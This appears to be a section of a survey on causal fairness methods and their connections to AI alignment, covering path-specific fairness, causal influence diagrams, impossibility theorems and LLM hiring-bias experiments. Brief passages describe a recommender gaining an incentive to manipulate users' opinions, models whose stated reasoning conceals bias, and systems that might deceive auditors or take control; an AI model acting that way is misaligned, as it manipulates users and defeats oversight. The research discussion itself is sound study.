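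### Correcting a decision along unfair paths

Counterfactual fairness treats every influence of the attribute as unfair, including the influence of sex on a freely chosen department. Kusner and colleagues sketched a version limited to certain paths, and Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) developed it into a practical method. Under her definition, a decision is fair if it stays the same when the attribute changes only along the unfair paths.

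In the linear model, a woman with Q = 10 and D = 3 scores 50 − 5 + 20 + 9 = 74. If only the direct path is unfair, the correction removes the 5-point penalty and raises her score to 79.

If the path through department is unfair too, her D needs correcting. The model predicts an average D of 2 for women, and hers is 1 higher. Without the influence of sex, her D would be 4 + 1 = 5 and her score would be 50 + 20 + 15 = 85.

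Nabi and Shpitser's method gives her a lower score. It limits the unfair effect during training, then averages over the variables that the effect passes through. If training sets both unfair coefficients to zero, the average D is 4 and her score is 50 + 20 + 12 = 82. The missing 3 points come from her individual variation, which the averaging discards. Any other woman with Q = 10 would also get 82, whatever department she chose. Nabi and Shpitser consider such losses unavoidable, because the recorded D comes from the unfair world and using it fully would bring the discrimination back. Chiappa instead corrects the recorded value and keeps its individual variation.

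Real data are rarely linear, so Chiappa used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that infers hidden variables from data. The designer first supplies the causal graph and marks the unfair paths. Each variable on an unfair path gets a hidden variable to represent individual variation, and the network learns to infer these hidden variables from a person's record.

During training, a penalty discourages the hidden variables from having different distributions for men and women. Without it, any influence of sex that the model failed to capture could end up in these variables, which are supposed to describe only the individual, and remain after the correction. To make a decision, the system samples the person's hidden variables, recalculates the affected characteristics with sex set to the baseline along the unfair paths, and averages the resulting predictions.

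Chiappa tested the method on UCI Adult, a standard data set of 48,842 people, by predicting whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Following Nabi and Shpitser, she counted the direct effect of sex and any effect through marital status as unfair.

| Method | Accuracy on UCI Adult |
|---|---|
| Chiappa's model, uncorrected | 82.7% |
| Corrected, no penalty | 81.2% |
| Corrected, at the penalty she judged fair | about 78% |
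| Corrected, strongest penalty | 73.4% |
| Nabi and Shpitser's method, almost no constraint | 73.8% |
| Nabi and Shpitser's method, unfair effect nearly removed | 73.4% |

The rival method lost most of its accuracy before the constraint had any effect, which supports Chiappa's claim that averaging causes the loss. But her own method was no more accurate at the strongest penalty, so its advantage depends on whether the setting that gave 78% accuracy is fair. She judged it fair because histograms of the hidden variables looked similar for women and men. Measuring the unfair effect left in the decisions would have given stronger evidence. About 76% of the people in the data set earned $50,000 or less, so always predicting the lower bracket would have been more accurate than any of the results near 73%.

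On German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants, accuracy stayed at 76.0% with or without the correction and at every penalty. The test set had only 300 people, too few to reliably detect a small loss in accuracy.

In a later talk, *Path-specific effects and ML fairness*, Chiappa argued that most real cases of unfairness require analyzing selected paths, but acknowledged that doing so is challenging.

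### Does the conflict between criteria disappear?

Chiappa and Isaac conclude that the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity is "irrelevant" to COMPAS. Both criteria compare predictions with recorded arrests. They argue that if unfair policing has influenced those records, neither criterion is a suitable test of fairness, so it does not matter that a tool cannot meet both.

The argument is sound as a criticism of the labels, but correcting the labels does not always end the conflict. If every difference in base rates comes from unfair paths, a full correction makes the base rates equal and the impossibility proofs no longer apply. Kusner and colleagues make this point about counterfactual fairness. If some paths are fair, a difference in base rates can remain. In the admissions example, correcting only the direct path leaves women 6 points behind equally qualified men on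 average. If the college admits everyone above a fixed corrected score, a smaller share of women will normally qualify, so the same conflict will arise for any imperfect prediction of who qualifies.

For COMPAS, whether the corrected base rates still differ depends on the disputed path from race through prior convictions. If that path counts as fair, as in Nabi and Shpitser's illustration, the rates will probably still differ, though the gap might be small enough for a tool to meet both criteria approximately. But nobody has a record of who would have been arrested under even-handed policing, so courts that use such tools still have to rely on the existing labels.

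### When the graph or the effect is unknown

All these methods need a causal graph, and data alone rarely determine which graph is right. Even with the correct graph, an effect may be unidentifiable, meaning models that give different values for the effect fit the same data equally well. This happens in the Berkeley case if some unrecorded quality, such as ambition, influences both the department an applicant chooses and the chance of admission.

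Claims about individuals are even harder to check. Suppose a college admits half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants. Sex may make no difference to any applicant's result, or half of the applicants might get in only if they were men and the other half only if they were women. In either case, an experiment that randomized the sex listed on application forms would produce a 50% admission rate for both sexes. Kusner and colleagues accept that the assumptions behind such claims are generally unfalsifiable and recommend treating counterfactual models as provisional.

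One response is to calculate a range for the unfair effect instead of a single number. In *PC-Fairness*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) find the smallest and largest unfair effects among all the causal models that fit both the data and a given graph. If even the largest is negligible, it matters little which of those models is correct. The method allows for hidden common causes, but someone must still supply the graph.

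Nabi and Shpitser suggest either measuring the missing factor or finding a larger set of paths whose combined effect is identifiable and limiting that effect. The second option works only if the effects along all the paths have the same direction, because otherwise a benefit along one path could hide discrimination along another. They reject deleting arrows from the model until the effect becomes identifiable, because fairness in a false model doesn't guarantee fairness in the real world. In separate work, Kusner and colleagues developed a way to make a predictor approximately fair under several competing causal models at once.

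### Policies that are worse on every goal

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, object to causal criteria even when the causal graph is known. They simulated 100,000 college applicants from two racial groups, one of which had fewer educational opportunities. For each causal criterion they tested, they found a policy that produced both more graduates and a more diverse student body than the policy that satisfied the criterion. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the same is true of counterfactual and path-specific fairness for almost every distribution of applicants.

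In their example, the college sees only race and test scores, and it can satisfy counterfactual fairness only by admitting students by lottery. The proof starts with the applicants who have the best chance of admission. Counterfactual fairness requires their chance to equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group. If they might have had any test score, that average can match the highest chance only if everyone in the other group has the highest chance too. Applying the same argument to the other group shows that every applicant has the same chance. The result was the same when the researchers treated only the path through educational opportunity and test scores as unfair. If the college also saw age, which race does not influence, it would admit students by age alone.

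The lottery result does not hold in cases like the linear example above, where changing race shifts everyone's test score by the same amount. The college can then satisfy the criterion by setting thresholds that differ by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. Some versions of path-specific fairness compare broader groups of applicants and also avoid the lottery, but better policies typically still exist.

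"Better" here means preferred by decision-makers who want more graduates and are neutral or favourable towards diversity. Individual applicants can still lose their places under the alternative policy, and someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to influence a decision could reject the policy whatever its results. The objection to causal criteria is strongest against people who adopt one to help a disadvantaged group, since it may leave that group with fewer places. Nilforoshan and colleagues would instead use causal models to predict each policy's consequences and choose a policy on that basis, though they acknowledge that it is difficult to estimate the consequences and to agree on their value.

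### Whether race and sex are separable causes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question the arrows that leave the sensitive attribute. Causal graphs assume modularity, which means that a researcher can change one mechanism while the others stay the same. In the Berkeley graph, this implies that if men and women chose departments in the same way, sex would still be the same thing and have the same direct effect on admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that patterns such as differing department choices are part of what sex is as a social category. They compare this to Catholicism, where belief in the resurrection is part of what makes the religion what it is, rather than an effect of being Catholic.

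They also ask why the direct path is unfair. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational but isn't discriminating in the usual sense, because earlobes have no social significance. Rejecting women is different because sex affects people's prospects in many other areas of life. On this view, the "indirect effects" that a causal graph separates from sex help explain why the direct effect is wrong.

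Kusner and colleagues defended treating race and sex as causes. They argued that an intervention on race is shorthand for many specific changes, some of which researchers can make, such as randomising the names on job applications. This defence works well for the direct path, which concerns how a decision-maker would respond to the same application if the applicant appeared to be of another race or sex.

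It works less well for the path through department choice. To ask what a woman would have studied as a man, we have to imagine a different upbringing and decide which details of her life to keep. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that counterfactual fairness has no definite meaning until someone chooses which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. In the linear example, the correction from 74 to 79 only requires us to suppose that the college treats the applicant as a man, while the further correction to 85 requires an account of the life she would have led as one.

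## What does fairness research share with alignment, and where do they differ?

Fairness and alignment researchers both worry about systems that optimise an objective successfully and still do something their designers did not want. Some use the same mathematics to predict when this will happen, and both fields have proofs that certain reasonable demands conflict. The two groups disagree about which harms matter most and how far methods that work on a hiring tool will help with much more capable systems.

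### One kind of diagram for two problems

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also includes a decision and a utility, the quantity the system tries to maximise. Arrows into the decision show what information the system has when it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used these diagrams to work out how an optimal system would behave, even when nobody knows the exact strength of each influence.

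A policy is a rule for making the decision, and it responds to a variable if changing that variable could change the decision. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

In their main fairness example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and therefore the grade. Gender has no effect on grades. To find possible response incentives, an analyst first deletes the arrows from any inputs that cannot improve the prediction, which here means the arrow from gender. The analyst then looks for a path along the remaining arrows to the decision. The path from race through high school to predicted grade remains, so race can have a response incentive even though it is not an input.

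Everitt and colleagues proved that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive if and only if all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to it. In their example, a predictor is given a student's high school, which carries information about race. A poorly trained predictor might still use gender, but the objective can reward only the unfairness over race. Their remedy is to withhold the high school from the system, which removes the incentive but also deprives the system of a useful input.

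Their second example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for each click. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence later clicks. This path from decision to reward can give the system an incentive to change those opinions, for example by stirring up strong emotions that make the user's clicks easier to predict. The researchers suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that manipulating the user would not increase the reward.

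Fairness and alignment problems can both be analysed with causal diagrams, but the concern in the university example is that the applicant's race influences the decision, whereas in the recommendation example it is that the decision influences the user. A response incentive isn't always bad, since an AI system should respond when somebody presses its shutdown button. In both settings, the diagrams show which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, and using them requires knowing the causal graph.

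### Unfairness that the objective adds

Ashurst, Everitt, Carey and colleagues used similar diagrams to explain introduced unfairness, such as the much wider gap between men and women that all-or-nothing (zero-one) loss produced in their hiring test. They proved that an objective can reward this kind of amplification only if some useful input is statistically related to the sensitive attribute, a condition that is easy to meet.

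For squared error and some other loss functions, the best prediction is the average label of people with the same inputs. With these functions, a gap can grow only if the model isn't given the sensitive attribute and could predict better with it. Giving the model the attribute therefore removes the incentive to widen the gap.

For example, in an invented music course, half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. On the final test, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of the others pass, regardless of sex, so the labels are fair. The model has to predict the final result from an earlier test that is biased against women. All high-aptitude men pass the earlier test, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude students, 5% of each sex pass it. The predictions that minimize squared error are as follows.

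| | Predicted chance without sex as an input | Predicted chance with sex as an input |
|---|---|---|
| Man who passed the first test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Woman who passed the first test | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Man who failed the first test | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Woman who failed the first test | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Average for men | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| Average for women | 0.480 | 0.500 |

A model that isn't given students' sex cannot adjust for the fact that some talented women, but no talented men, failed the first test. Adding sex as an input closes the gap in the averages but slightly disadvantages the women who passed. Neither version is counterfactually fair, because some of the women who failed would have passed if they had been men. Whether designers should add or withhold information therefore depends on the kind of unfairness they want to prevent.

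It is less clear how often an objective introduces unfairness in practice. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models that met the conditions for each type of loss. The gap between groups grew by more than 0.01 in 20% of the models with all-or-nothing loss and in 16% of those with the better-behaved kind, but random models may not resemble real data. For yes-or-no labels, equal error rates across groups prevent introduced unfairness, because the gap in positive predictions then cannot exceed the gap in base rates.

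An unfair effect can also move onto a path that people have judged fair. Suppose reviewers score CVs and consider degrees in maths and statistics equally good, worth 5 points each. They then add a point for men and subtract one for women. Four-fifths of the mathematicians are men and four-fifths of the statisticians are women. A model that sees only the degree, and learns from these scores with squared error, will predict:

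Maths: 5 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 5.6

Statistics: 5 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 4.4

The average gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, but the model now penalises statistics degrees because women study statistics, even though the reviewers valued the two degrees equally. An auditor who had approved the path through degree as fair would miss this penalty. Ashurst and colleagues warn that methods such as Nabi and Shpitser's, which limit an unfair path-specific effect during training, risk moving that effect onto a path that nobody is checking.

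### Impossibility results in both fields

Eckersley (2019) argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. Such a function ranks every possible outcome against every other. His evidence came from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, and especially from the philosopher Arrhenius's theorems.

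The simplest of these theorems starts with a population of very happy people. Making them all happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living does not seem to make things worse. Replacing this unequal population with an equal one of the same size, in which everyone is slightly better off than the added people were, seems at least as good. Raising everyone's welfare a little more is clearly better. If these judgements are right, the resulting population, which is huge and has very low welfare, must be better than the original. Yet most people think that some very happy population is at least as good as any population of that kind. These judgements form a cycle, so no complete ranking is consistent with all of them.

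Eckersley proposed leaving some comparisons undecided. He proved that at least two of the judgements in such a circle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would determine it. A system facing an undecided comparison could do nothing, ask a person or choose at random, though he considered none of these options ideal. Learning the objective from human feedback does not avoid the problem if the system still ends up with a complete ranking.

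He cited the fairness impossibility theorems as another sign of the trouble competing objectives cause, and he included criminal risk assessment among the high-stakes uses he had in mind. The comparison holds in one important respect, because several demands are attractive separately but cannot all be met together, so more computing power will not remove the need to choose.

The comparison with population ethics is loose in other respects. The conflict between fairness criteria depends on facts about the world. It disappears if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and it can be small enough to tolerate. In population ethics the judgements themselves conflict, so no new facts would resolve the problem. Leaving the question undecided is also less useful for fairness. A court's software could withhold its score and leave the decision to a judge, but the same theorems apply to the judge's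 predictions.

More recent arguments that alignment has no single target rest mainly on disagreement between people. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that human values conflict, are hard to infer from behaviour, and change over time, partly because of AI. One of his examples comes from fairness research. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed gender stereotypes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. They had to judge which associations were harmful, and they removed the one between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female".

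Some philosophers reply that AI should follow principles people choose through a fair process, which does not require everyone to share the same values. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values but objects that people must then agree on what makes a process fair. This difficulty is smaller than he suggests, because courts and legislatures also work under disputed procedures, and their decisions can still be better or worse.

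### Fairness in the specifications of language models

Part of a language model's specification is ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic uses written principles to generate feedback for training its models. An earlier version of the *Model Spec* included the instruction "Uphold fairness", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

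OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that AI should be "fair, safe, and freely available" and argues that public clarity about how models behave matters for both fairness and safety. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not.

Fairness researchers distinguish several criteria, and an instruction to uphold fairness does not specify which one to use. A model may take the instruction to mean treating every group identically. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) tested whether models can tell when groups should be treated differently. American law, for instance, makes men but not women subject to the military draft, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball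 cap.

The team wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions on eight topics. Half required a model to distinguish between groups, and half required it to treat them alike. Some had factual answers, while others depended on stated values, such as the view that a false assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype. Of the ten models they tested in late 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o looked the fairest on existing tests, with scores of at least 0.95 out of 1. The same two models rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions.

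Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising differences that mattered. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to distinguish between groups when they should not have. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded identical treatment, so those tests could not reveal this problem.

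*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often can identify relevant differences between groups but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. Its method has the model first identify any relevant difference and then decide. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this worked significantly better than asking for the decision in one step.

A correct instruction can also fail. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen job candidates whose CVs differed only in the name, which suggested the candidate's race and sex. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. When the prompts contained little other information, the four open models they tested invited Black and White candidates to interview at rates within 2 percentage points of each other.

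Then the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates, and deleting Meta's language about diversity made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the bias, but the bias returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

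The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the researchers examined 63 CVs on which changing the candidate's apparent race or sex reversed the decision, and the reasoning never mentioned either. This matters for alignment too, because some researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, or vector, at each layer. They found the direction u in which this activity differed on average between, say, Black and White candidates, and the midpoint b between the two groups along it. While the model ran, they moved each activity vector v to that midpoint:

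v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and usually to below 1. It also worked when models inferred race from membership in a historically Black college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internals and may be unsuitable for questions like Wang's, where the right answer depends on the group. The experiments covered only two racial groups and two sexes, and typically left out detailed job descriptions.

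The two experiments show different kinds of failure under the three-part division of safety research. A prompt is misspecified if it calls for identical treatment where the law requires a distinction. The hiring experiment showed a robustness failure, because the instruction was right but the models stopped following it when irrelevant details changed.

### One problem or several?

At the 2019 workshop, one panel concluded that progress in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, would help with every safety problem. The hiring experiment supports that view. But according to Krakovna, the panel also warned that near-term solutions may not be general enough for value alignment, even where the near-term and long-term problems are similar. Another panel wanted social scientists to contribute more to formal definitions of fairness.

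*Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) argues that "alignment" covers three competing ideals: a system should reliably do its task, it should not worsen harmful social trends, and advanced AI should not take control from humans. Bias belongs mainly to the second. These ideals can conflict. For example, reducing the false statements that language models make may help society, but it also makes the models more competent, which could be dangerous if they have harmful goals.

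The distinction is useful, but the evidence for conflict is still thin. Jha and colleagues say future research should examine how reducing a model's false statements affects its capacity for scheming. They also accept that some work, such as filtering training data, can serve several ideals at once. Their stronger point is about systems that might deceive the people testing them. An audit that compares a lending model's error rates between groups normally assumes that the model will behave the same way after the audit, but researchers who fear an AI takeover cannot assume this.

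LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues for treating fairness and alignment together. He traces misalignment to three sources: objectives that don't match the real goal, people's limited information about what a system is doing, and conflicts between the people it affects. Predictive policing can involve all three. Arrest records are a poor measure of crime, they don't show how the police collected them, and the communities under most scrutiny have the least power to correct the system. LaCroix therefore proposes asking whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", a question similar to the one fairness researchers ask about error rates.

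His account fits the hospital algorithm and COMPAS well. It is less helpful for deciding whether a technique that works on such systems would also restrain a system trying to evade control, and the 2019 warning was about that kind of transfer.

Alignment researchers could still learn from fairness research about stating their target. Fairness researchers have dozens of precise definitions and argue about which to use, whereas much of the alignment literature does not define the values AI should follow. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values. Many relied instead on people's preferences between pairs of outputs. The sample somewhat exaggerates this reliance because the team drew it from papers citing four influential works, most of which are about training models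 on such preferences.
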